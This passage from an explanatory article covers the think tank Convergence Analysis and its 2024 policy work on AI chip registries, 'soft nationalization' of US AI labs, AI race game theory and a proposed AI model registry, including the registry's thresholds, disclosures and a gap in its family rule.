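# Convergence Analysis on AI model registries and soft nationalization

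## Convergence Analysis and its first policy reports

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit think tank that studies how governments and societies might cope with very powerful AI. In 2024 its researchers published an essay and a report on the relation between the state and the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The essay, on "soft nationalization", predicts that the US government will gain increasing control over the leading AI companies through policy measures, without needing to own them. The researchers endorse none of the measures they list, and Convergence does not campaign for a state takeover of AI companies. The report recommends model registries, government databases in which developers would have to record their frontier models and specified facts about them.

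The registry proposal grew out of a paper on registering AI chips and a survey of AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and China, both from the spring of 2024.

### The organisation

Convergence Analysis began as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, whom it names as its founders. They studied existential risk, the danger that some event or technology wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. According to *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024), the two worked with various collaborators from 2017 to 2021. They published some of their findings on the EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites where much of the writing on AI risk first appears, and advised groups such as the investment firm Lionheart Ventures. They then spent about two years building a larger team, and in March 2024 relaunched Convergence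 as an institute for AI scenario and governance research.

The relaunched institute had three programmes: one on scenarios for the future of AI, one on policy, and one on public awareness, which produced a podcast and a popular book. Kristoffersson and Cheng justified the policy programme by arguing that dozens of public appeals had called for particular AI policies, but few people had worked out whether a given policy was feasible, whether it would do what its backers hoped, and what unintended harm it might cause. Convergence would take individual proposals and answer those questions at length. The chip paper follows that plan very closely.

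Convergence Analysis did this work on a small budget. In 2024 it published 20 articles on a budget of $950,000, of which $768,000 went on salaries and associated costs. The launch announcement mentions a team of ten, while the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, reports that the staff grew from eight to nine over the year. Income was about $800,000, including $300,000 that earlier funders had already promised, the largest single item. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $280,000 under a call for proposals on the concentration of power and another $77,000 for a conference on the economics of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $87,000, and new individual donors gave $50,000.

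At the time of the review, Convergence Analysis expected to run out of money in June 2025. It asked for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 as a reserve. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's big funding round that year, lists Convergence only as the charity that receives $66,000 on behalf of another group, Modeling Cooperation.

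Convergence was still at work in spring 2026, on a smaller scale. *AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, sought $250,000 for a Convergence project to set out what governments need in place before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Gwyn Glasser led the project, with support from Elliot McKernon and Kristoffersson. Donors and a small advance grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid for about one full-time researcher over the previous year. The project's money was due to last until May 2026, and Glasser's team warned that without more they would probably pause it indefinitely. There is little evidence of activity after that month.

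Glasser and McKernon, who both co-wrote the registry report, had stayed at Convergence. Deric Cheng, who led its governance work in 2024 and contributed to both of the spring reports, had left. He now describes himself as research director of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the economic gains from AI. Convergence itself had already turned towards economics by early 2025, when its largest project dealt with economic policy after AGI.

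### Kristoffersson's role

Kristoffersson is the chief executive, and his EA Forum profile still listed that position in June 2026. He co-signed the launch announcement, but he is not a named author of the soft nationalization essay or the registry report, and the report's acknowledgements do not mention him.

Kristoffersson seems to have made no public statement of his own on model registries or government control of AI companies, and his forum comments deal with other topics. In 2025 he wrote that he might personally allow ten years for a great technological transformation, whereas in 2020 he might have said twenty or thirty. He asked an advocate of pausing AI development to respond to the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could ruin the chance of getting one when it matters most. He also wrote that the governance the world needs depends on the kind of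 AI that people end up building, and remarked on LessWrong that technological development is not good by default.

The 2026 funding appeal comes a little closer, citing the nationalization of frontier labs as an example of a hard trade-off because it might secure democratic control but also raise the risk of a slide into authoritarian rule. But this is one example in another researcher's project pitch, so it is weak evidence of the chief executive's position.

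### Compute, registration and licensing

A government that wants to regulate only frontier models needs a way to identify them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. This is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and as developers learn to get more out of each operation, they can train more capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

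Governments already use registration outside AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US businesses that handle food, which must register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and provide a name, an address, the categories of food and contact details. Licensing is stricter than registration because a business cannot begin the activity until the government gives permission. European chemicals law uses both. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and supply safety data, but they need special authorisation for substances of high concern.

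Registration and licensing can be hard to tell apart. If a developer must register a model before releasing it, releasing an unregistered model is unlawful, and the requirement may feel to the developer much like a licence. The difference is discretion, because an official who runs a pure registry cannot refuse a complete and accurate entry.

### The chip registry paper

In April 2024, Convergence published its first full policy study, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024). It examined what would happen if the US government required companies to register high-end AI chips and report their transfer. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can supply them, so chips are easier to track than software.

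The immediate purpose was to catch smugglers, who were still getting such chips into China even though the Biden administration had repeatedly tightened export controls. Cheng sketched legislation that would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to set up a register with extra funding. Manufacturers would register the chips they made, and owners would report each transfer. Cheng also considered building security features into the chips themselves, but thought these would be hard to implement, could probably be bypassed, and were therefore unlikely to be part of any policy the government adopted soon.

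Registering manufacture looked easy because Nvidia and AMD together held more than 95% of the market, and officials would have to deal with only two or three companies. Tracking transfers around the world looked much harder. The United States already makes its own companies report transfers of military technology, but Cheng found no precedent for making a foreign organisation report that it had sold something to another foreign organisation. The US government could try to do this by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threatening to cut off anyone who refused. Allies would probably object to that much American surveillance.

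Nvidia knows its direct customers, but smuggling tends to happen later, when a reseller passes the chips to a second buyer, who passes them to a third. The part of the register that is cheap to run would therefore catch the least smuggling. Cheng forecast an immediate drop in smuggling if a register were enforced worldwide, but that forecast depends on the part that would require the drastic expansion of American law.

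The president could order the bureau to build a register but could not fund one without Congress, and the bureau was already badly short of resources. Although Cheng expected gridlock to keep Congress from passing legislation for a register in the near future, the paper's model policy is a bill.

Cheng argued that a chip register would not by itself slow innovation, because it restricts nothing. He acknowledged that once the government knows who holds which chips, it can more easily cap the computing power any one organisation may have. He counted this as a benefit because it prepares the way for later regulation, but a company that fears a cap has good reason to oppose the register. The same arguments for and against apply to a registry of models.

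Convergence Analysis's own review of the year is the main source for what happened next. Convergence reported that the chip proposal led to a joint one, written with researchers from the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The joint proposal went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired it. It was "ultimately tabled", which in American usage means set aside, though Convergence thought it might come back. Convergence gave no bill number and mentioned no vote. Cheng's paper came out on 12 April and the joint proposal reached the committee the same month, so the collaboration had presumably started before the paper was public.

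CNAS (2024) had proposed the idea before Convergence did, recommending a chip registry combined with random inspections in comments to the government in February 2024. It is hard to say how much the Convergence paper added to the effort, since CNAS researchers took part in it and had already put forward its central idea. Congress did return to the underlying problem. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the same committee had advanced a batch of export control bills, and that the Chip Security Act, a separate measure against the diversion of American chips to China and other adversaries, was moving through Congress.

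### What governments already required in 2024

Convergence published its survey of AI regulation as a series of posts and then, in May 2024, as a single report, which was its most-read publication that year. The chapter on registries, *AI Model Registries* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024), appeared as a post in March and shares its main title with the later registry report. It reviews the registration requirements that the three big regulators had written.

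China had introduced the earliest and most extensive registration rules. From 2021, providers of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file with a government registry. Within ten days of publication, they had to submit the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The rules mainly targeted feeds like TikTok's. Later rules extended the duty to systems that generate synthetic voice, text, images or video, and then to generative AI such as large language models. Cheng and McKernon saw the registry primarily as a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims.

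The EU's AI Act, which was not yet in force in March 2024, classified AI systems by use and would require "high-risk" systems to be registered in a database kept by the European Commission. The risks were mostly to fairness, justice, and access to basics such as health care and education. A general model would not have to be registered just because it was very capable. Entries would contain little information, and Cheng and McKernon thought the database would serve mainly as a contact directory alongside the Act's much heavier requirements.

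Only the United States had tied the duty to the scale of the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, a one followed by 26 zeros. A company above it had to report on several matters:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
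- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the holder guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its maximum, would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

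No model then in existence had crossed that threshold. Convergence Analysis concluded in the same chapter that the American reporting requirement would first affect the next generation of models, in 2024 or 2025, and inferred that the administration was being careful not to slow American labs. That is a fair reading of the politics, but it gets the rule slightly wrong, because the order covered planned training as well as finished models. A company preparing a large enough training run would have had to report before any such model existed.

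In its review of the year, Convergence credits this survey with showing that model registration was neglected and with leading directly to the registry report. The neglect was in research, since Cheng and McKernon had observed that all the leading governments already had some form of registry. But those governments didn't agree on what a registry was for, which models belonged in it, or what developers should have to disclose.

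Cheng and McKernon had not settled on whether AI should be licensed when they wrote the survey. Their main precedent was the regulation of medicines, including the clinical trials that a company must complete before it may sell a drug, and they expected many of these requirements to carry over to AI, which would amount to licensing. McKernon, Cheng and their co-authors had ruled out licensing by the time they wrote the registry report a few months later.

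## The 2024 essay on soft nationalization

On 27 August 2024, four months after his chip paper, Deric Cheng and his Convergence colleague Corin Katzke posted *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The essay is about how the US government would come to control the companies that build frontier models. Cheng and Katzke complained that people were making plans for AI safety without a realistic model of what the government would do, and they set out to supply one.

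The 2024 essay uses "total nationalization" in the traditional sense, in which a government takes full ownership and control of a private company or industry. "Soft nationalization" covers a wide range of policy levers that a government can use to increase its control over what a private company or industry does, perhaps achieving its main goals without full ownership. The term also describes a process in which officials use these levers one after another as their concerns grow.

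Under these definitions, a government that chose a company's executives and decided who could buy its models would still be practising soft nationalization if private investors owned the shares. That makes the forecast rather easy to satisfy. Ownership isn't a firm dividing line, though, because the list of soft levers ends with a full government buyout.

### The four-step argument

Cheng and Katzke first observe that private American companies lead the field, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They cite one estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind in 2024 and another that Chinese chip development was five to ten years behind. They then argue that advanced AI will matter a great deal for national security, chiefly through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. In their view, the US government puts military and technological superiority first and treats any challenge to it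 as an unacceptable threat, so it will extend its control over the leading companies wherever their work touches national security. They think this had already started with the 2022 export controls on advanced chips.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, from which the essay also infers that the United States will not slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China. The same premise limits how far control can go, because a government that wants to stay ahead has reason to supervise its AI companies but also to avoid holding them back. The essay relies on both reasons.

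### The case against total nationalization

Cheng and Katzke were arguing mainly with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task, to arrive very quickly. He predicted that the government would respond with a new Manhattan Project, bringing all frontier research into a single state-led effort. Cheng and Katzke called such predictions "unrealistic and reductive", but their disagreement with him is narrower than that suggests, since they acknowledged in a footnote that he had also alluded to looser arrangements such as defence contracts.

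Convergence Analysis expected American policymakers to see a takeover as a threat to the lead they wanted to protect. A takeover would remove competition and the variety of approaches it brings, and would reverse a trend towards private provision that began in the 1980s.

The companies' size was another obstacle. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. Seizing only the AI labs would still wreck the companies' long-term plans and sink their share prices, and it would meet massive legal and political resistance. Nvidia, which had about 80% of the AI chip market, was worth $3 trillion, and the essay called a lawful and affordable government purchase hard to imagine.

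Finally, they thought the government wouldn't need to own these companies, because some combination of lesser measures would probably meet its security needs at much lower cost. They allowed that it might still nationalize them completely as a last resort.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks. It fits Google and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic build little besides AI, so a government could take them over without acquiring a search engine or a social network. It could also own the labs and keep buying chips from a private Nvidia. The argument that lesser measures would be enough is much better, since few governments would take on the burden of ownership if inspections and contracts got them what they wanted. But this argument holds only if the government's aims stay fairly modest.

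Some outside evidence supports the essay's argument. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws lessons from games that simulate a race to develop radically transformative AI. In these games, complete nationalization was harder and less common in the United States than in China. American attempts usually came late in the game and often took the form of a public-private partnership. This support is modest because such games mostly show what the players find plausible.

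### The thirteen sets of levers

The longest part of the essay lists policy levers, arranged in thirteen sets and four groups. Each set ranges from levers close to ordinary regulation to levers close to state control, and the essay cites precedents for many of them.

| Group and its sets | A mild lever | A strong lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management: oversight, management, joint projects | Officials stationed permanently inside the company, like the resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Government approval or appointment of key executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
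| Operations: limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | Compulsory reports on how people use and misuse the models, like the suspicious activity reports that banks file | A ban on development above a set threshold, like the US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous |
| Security: staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity, containment of models | Compulsory reports of cyber incidents, as in defence contracts | Limits on researchers' foreign travel, as in the Manhattan Project |
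| Finance: shareholdings, profits and taxes | A minority stake of perhaps 10–25%, for which the authors cite no precedent | A full buyout, as with the railway company Conrail in 1976 |

In the set on development, for example, the lowest step only requires companies to report milestones such as frontier training runs. The next step requires them to get government approval before starting a run above a certain size. The third requires licenses for all work on advanced AI, with regular renewals, modelled on the FDA's approval of medicines, and the last step is a ban.

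The mild levers include a chip registry of the kind Cheng had studied that spring and reporting on large training runs, which is close to the model registry that Convergence recommended six weeks later. The authors offer no precedent for some of the strongest levers. For example, the government might merge key labs into a federal agency. It might also become the employer of the labs' key staff and decide where they work, which the authors note would involve conscription.

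Most of the precedents for taking over ownership or management are rescues. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were failing when the government took charge of them. General Motors, the precedent for a majority stake, was bankrupt, and Conrail was built out of bankrupt railways. The owners of these companies had little left to lose, so the cases are a poor guide to the takeover of a thriving AI company, whose owners would have much more at stake and plenty of money to fight it in court.

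### The three scenarios

Cheng and Katzke wrote three scenarios to show how a government might combine levers, and stressed that they weren't claiming any of them was likely. In the second, set in late 2029, American intelligence agencies learn that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight without human direction and could get past American and Taiwanese air defences. China has tied its AI labs closely to its defence industry and spent tens of billions of dollars on military AI, while the United States has been fairly hands-off. The news leaks, the public is alarmed, and the US government uses five levers in response.

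The scenario starts with a development partnership, in which AI companies and the government build models for military use. The essay's precedent is Skunk Works, the Lockheed unit that developed secret aircraft. But here the government requires the labs to devote substantial resources to military AI, which goes well beyond an ordinary defence contract. The government also makes security clearances compulsory for key researchers and engineers, so that officials can check their backgrounds, keep monitoring them and restrict what they pass on. Strict export controls on research then limit what the companies may share with people in countries that aren't American allies. The essay's precedent for these controls is the control of cryptography in the 1950s.

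The fourth lever is to appoint government representatives to the companies' boards, to make sure that the labs' work speeds up defence projects and that important advances stay secure. Finally, because existing export controls have failed to stop chip smuggling, the government introduces permits for the most advanced chips, a step that goes further than a chip registry.

Under the full package, the government would have a say in what the labs build, who works on it, whom they may talk to and what hardware they use, without buying any shares. The essay rates this as a medium level of control. It doesn't explain what legal power would let the government put directors on the boards of healthy private companies, or whether Congress would have to create one. The feasibility of the whole package may well depend on that.

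In the 2027 scenario, which the essay rates as low control, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The United States responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, placing liaison officers in the labs and funding joint research that pays better. The rating seems too low for restrictions that can forbid a researcher to take a job abroad.

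The 2035 scenario is the high-control case. A biotech start-up develops an AI technique that makes it easy to design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans private research on the technique. This is the only total nationalization in the three scenarios, but because the company is a start-up, it doesn't test the claim that the big AI companies are too large to take over.

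### Objections and replies

Readers on the two forums were mostly friendly. One welcomed the term because it avoided a false choice between nationalizing the companies and leaving them alone. The main criticism came from Akash, a LessWrong commenter who supported the work overall but thought the section on total nationalization treated AI like a normal technology. Akash suspected that if the government became very concerned about superintelligence, it would find a way around the economic and legal obstacles, leading to full nationalization or something practically indistinguishable from it.

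Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It could direct the use of AI in cybersecurity and weapons and keep the technology from China while owning little or no stake in the companies and mostly leaving their commercial business alone. Given the legal and political trouble ownership would bring, he was unsure what it would add. He also saw a wide gap between policymakers, who were thinking about current security problems, and AI researchers, who were thinking about superintelligence. Even if total nationalization was the eventual outcome, policymakers might need three to five years to become as concerned as the researchers, and they would try some of the lesser levers in the meantime.

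Cheng conceded a lot in his reply about timing. If a government tries the lesser levers on its way to a takeover, the essay describes a phase, and Aschenbrenner could still be right about where it leads. Cheng said nearly as much to another reader, writing that the success or failure of the early levers would probably determine whether the government took full control. He also assumed that governments would have those years, which someone who expects very fast progress would dispute.

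The distinction between ownership and control is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Akash's point. Cheng was describing a government concerned with particular military and security uses. A government that feared superintelligence itself would want control over the training and release of all models, including commercial ones, because the models themselves would be the danger. It might well get that control without buying shares. Cheng and Katzke could then claim that their forecast had come true, and Akash could reply that the difference between ownership and control no longer mattered.

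Another commenter wondered whether the government could use informal, mostly unannounced pressure to get as much control as nationalization would give it, and asked whether such pressure had influenced the recent changes to OpenAI's board. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, had joined the board in 2024. Cheng noted that Nakasone had technically retired, but wondered how far the appointment was meant to prepare OpenAI for working with the government on cybersecurity. He did not address the broader question about informal pressure. This is a serious gap, since nearly all the levers in the essay are formal measures that an outsider could observe. If informal pressure can achieve the same results as these measures, anyone who counts only the formal levers will underestimate how much control the state already has.

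One reader on the EA Forum objected to the term "soft nationalization", pointing out that most American industries are heavily regulated without being nationalized in any sense, and that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly deserve the label. The reader added that people who would accept some monitoring of AI companies might turn against it if they heard it called that. A reply on the authors' behalf accepted the objection for many of the individual levers, especially those for monitoring and oversight, and admitted that the authors had struggled to find one label for the whole range of government involvement.

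### Reception and the missing report

In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis reported that the essay "saw use" from researchers at the US AI Safety Institute (then the government's body for testing advanced models), the legal think tank LawAI and the Harvard AI Student Team. The essay also led to a presentation at Harvard. Convergence didn't explain how the researchers used it, but mentioned in the same review that its works featured in reading lists and courses at the institute and the student team, so in those two cases "use" may mean only that.

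The essay seems to have few independent citations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, cites it under the question of how a US national project for AI would most likely come about. The essay fits slightly awkwardly there because Cheng and Katzke had argued that a centralised project was unlikely, but the agenda also counts public-private partnerships as a possible route.

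The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, distinguishes soft from hard nationalization without mentioning Cheng and Katzke. The terms may have spread from their essay or arisen independently. The article describes soft nationalization as "already underway" in the United States and predicts that it will proceed in stages. The government would first seek to see what the companies were doing, then attach conditions to some training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified work. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck. This goes further than Cheng and Katzke, who listed levers the government could use and gave three illustrations but did not propose a general order of escalation.

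The essay called its list preliminary and promised a full report the next quarter on each lever's legal precedent, feasibility and side effects, and on how likely the government would be to use it in particular situations. That report seems never to have appeared. Convergence's review of the year lists only the August essay, and Cheng's later posts are on other subjects, increasingly the economics of AGI. Without the report, the forecast has a direction but no probabilities. Almost any new government measure towards AI companies would fit somewhere on the list, and the authors never said which measures would surprise them.

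### Later work on the same theme

In November 2024, after Donald Trump's election victory, Convergence published a post called *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, which continued the essay's discussion. It predicted deregulation and a reluctance to impose binding rules on AI companies, along with tighter controls on Chinese access to chips and more partnerships between AI companies and the military. It described chip registries as likely. It also predicted that the government would eventually restrict how companies trained the most capable models, what those models could do and who could use them, though this might take more than four years.

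Unlike the essay, the post gives advice. It urges people working on AI safety to look for common ground with national security, to talk about specific threats more than human extinction, and at least not to push for measures that plainly conflict with American security and economic interests. It argues that international treaties purely about AI safety stood little chance because they would mostly restrict American companies.

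Two months later, Katzke and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argued for such a treaty in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally to survive, as supporters of a race assume, then China would have good reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it was finished. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have so much power that American democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither raced, and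 that each would want to race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the printed table has the last two figures the other way round, but only the version given here fits the text.) With those numbers, a state does better to hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections therefore wouldn't have to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman think the enormous data centres needed for such a project would be hard to hide.

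The result depends on both governments believing in the dangers. A leader who thought America could win safely would put a much higher value on racing alone, and the trust dilemma would turn back into an ordinary arms race. The paper also acknowledges that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power. Convergence counted more than 400 downloads in the first month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the paper repeatedly, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the references for its argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

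## The 2024 proposal for AI model registries

About six weeks after the soft nationalization essay, Convergence published its proposal for model registries. The report is dated September 2024 but came out in October. McKernon, Glasser and Cheng wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. They want developers to register each qualifying model before releasing it to the public, and governments to keep the entries confidential.

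### The earlier call for a registry

Most of the basic design dates from July 2023, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time, and Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publisher, also collaborated on the 2024 report, though neither is a named author.

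The three wanted the threshold for registration to be near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers of models above it would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Registration would not necessarily bring other duties, although they thought it would be a good foundation for licensing if governments later wanted it.

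The 2024 report keeps the confidentiality and the ban on using unregistered models, and it rules out licensing as part of the registry. It adds numerical thresholds, a detailed list of what to disclose and rules for updating entries. It also relies on fines where Hadfield and colleagues had wanted officials to be able to remove a model from the registry if its developer made inadequate or deceptive disclosures. Removal would come close to revoking a licence, because nobody could lawfully use the model afterwards.

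### Aims and comparisons

McKernon and colleagues give the registry four aims. Officials could track the capabilities and risks of frontier models. They could also see which models a given rule covers and check that developers comply with it. Lawmakers could write new rules for particular kinds of model, using evidence they now lack. Finally, running the registry would build technical expertise among civil servants, so the report advises against outsourcing the work.

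The authors deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they list licensing, audits, compulsory off switches and restricted access to the most powerful models among the policies it could make possible. They say governments should adopt such policies only if the evidence shows a need. As with Cheng's chip register, a developer who opposes those policies still has a reason to oppose the registry.

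Much of the case for a registry rests on comparisons with other industries. The FDA records drug makers and their products, gives medical devices unique identifiers and collects reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers of harm. The European chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified and labelled but keeps its full composition confidential. The report argues that frontier AI has an unusually large effect on the economy for something that governments know so little about.

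These comparisons show that registration is an ordinary duty for a business. They are less useful for judging what registration can achieve alone, because the drug and chemical registers work alongside approval procedures, safety data and powers to restrict sales. The report leaves out those stronger powers because nobody yet knows how to test an AI model for safety as reliably as a drug. This is a good reason to start small, but it means the proposed registry would provide much less oversight than those industries face.

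### Which models would qualify

The report gives example thresholds, and a model would have to be registered if it met any one of them:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters, counting only the adjustable numbers that the model uses when it processes an input
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if developers trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier

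The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cybersecurity, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself. Biden's executive order applied the lower figure of 10^23 only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the report applies it much more broadly.

The first three thresholds overlap. Training compute is, by a standard approximation, about six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 10^12 active parameters would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the largest known training set when the report came out, was trained on about 16 trillion, so the parameter threshold would add few models to those covered by the compute threshold. The token threshold would add more, since a model with 50 billion active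 parameters trained on 10^14 tokens would qualify on its data alone, despite using only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

McKernon and colleagues say that their example values exclude every model released before January 2024, but this is doubtful for the high-risk threshold. The report cites an article on how good ChatGPT is at writing malware, and GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT came from, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. An official who took that article as proof that ChatGPT makes cyberattacks easier could require OpenAI to register it. Unless the threshold defines what counts as proof, it could cover many fairly ordinary models.

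### What developers would disclose

| Subject | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, business number, address, emergency contact, and the status and release date of each model version |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
| Size and compute | Total and active parameters, and all training compute including later fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model |
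| Data | Number of tokens, and types of data chosen from a list |
| Architecture | A general technical description that would not let a rival copy the model |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider |
| Security | How the developer protects the weights, data and source code |
| Tests | The methods and results of whatever evaluations the developer ran |
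| Use | The model's main purposes, and how the developer monitors it after release |

The figures for total parameters and compute would have to be accurate to within 10%, and the token count to within 5%.

Developers would not have to disclose where their training data came from or whether it was under copyright. Companies treat their data as a commercial advantage, and disclosure could expose them to lawsuits, so the report predicted that requiring it would cause a fight that would delay the whole registry. The report's summary lists the "provenance" of data among the things to include, but the detailed recommendations leave it for later.

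The proposal leaves out the locations of data centres mainly for security. A list of them would help anyone planning sabotage or espionage, and governments do not always protect such secrets well. The report cites a breach disclosed in 2015, in which hackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, and a break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. It also predicts that companies would resist and identifies no immediate use for the information.

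Testing would be voluntary because existing tests cannot show that a model is safe, and a compulsory test might give the public false confidence in any model that passed. Developers would report only the tests they had chosen to run. This would give companies a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, since those that do would have more of them to report. The government would see when a company had done little testing, but the report proposes no penalty for it.

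### Enforcement through customers

The registry would depend mainly on customers to enforce it. A business that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, and could be fined for failing to check. Similar rules already require banks to verify their customers' identities and American employers to check that their staff are allowed to work in the country. The report suggests starting these duties 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, so that businesses have time to learn about them. Fines on developers would be a secondary measure, set either as a daily sum or as a percentage of annual turnover. The report notes that European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but does not propose a percentage of its own.

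This arrangement needs fewer inspectors than a system that relies on fining developers, and it gives foreign developers who want American or European customers a reason to register. But businesses would have to decide whether an unregistered model was breaking the rules or was too small to qualify, and the facts that settle this, such as training compute, are often secret. The report predicts that developers will give their large customers a contractual guarantee. Customers would then be relying on the developer's word in the cases where an independent check matters most. A model whose weights are free to download may come with no contract.

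The public could search the registry only to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. Only approved officials could see everything else, because it could help competitors or people trying to misuse a model. The proposal also argues that a private registry would be easier to set up because it would face less public scrutiny. This is an odd argument for privacy, since Hadfield and colleagues had called it undemocratic for only companies to have this information, and the 2024 design would share it with officials but not with voters.

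### The family rule and its gap

Developers often release new versions of their models, and a full entry for each would be tedious for everyone involved. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer group related versions into a model family, as the FDA lets a company register different strengths of one drug together. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version in the family by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, training compute or amount of data. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name.

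Suppose a developer registers a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and then releases five more versions, each trained with 15% more compute than the one before. Model size and the amount of training data grow by less than 20% each time.

| Version | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase on the previous version | Increase on the full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 × 10^26 | – | – |
| First update | 1.15 × 10^26 | 15% | 15% |
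| Second update | 1.32 × 10^26 | 15% | 32% |
| Third update | 1.52 × 10^26 | 15% | 52% |
| Fourth update | 1.75 × 10^26 | 15% | 75% |
| Fifth update | 2.01 × 10^26 | 15% | 101% |

Training compute has doubled, and the developer has never had to submit a second full entry. If the rule compared each version with the last full entry, the developer would have to submit a new one at the second update.

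The proposal narrows this gap by also requiring developers to check their entries twice a year and correct anything out of date. If the family's entry has to describe its most capable version, as seems to be the intent, the developer would have to enter the higher figure at the next check. But that could be up to six months after release, and a full entry is meant to inform the government beforehand. A developer could release all five versions, a month apart, between two checks. It's also unclear whether a correction would have to include new test results and security details, or only the new number.

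The time limits are too long to help much. The report suggests in one passage that any version released more than three years after the first registration should get a full entry, and in another it requires a new family after two years. The limits exist because training methods keep improving. By the report's figure, the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight to nine months, so after two years each operation would achieve as much as six to eight did at the start.

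A 20% jump on a test of dangerous abilities would also require a full entry. This would be the best safeguard, but the proposal acknowledges that reliable tests of this kind don't exist yet. It has a sensible answer to a different loophole, in which a company puts all its models into one family. Every model in a family would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them.

### Unreleased models and an ageing threshold

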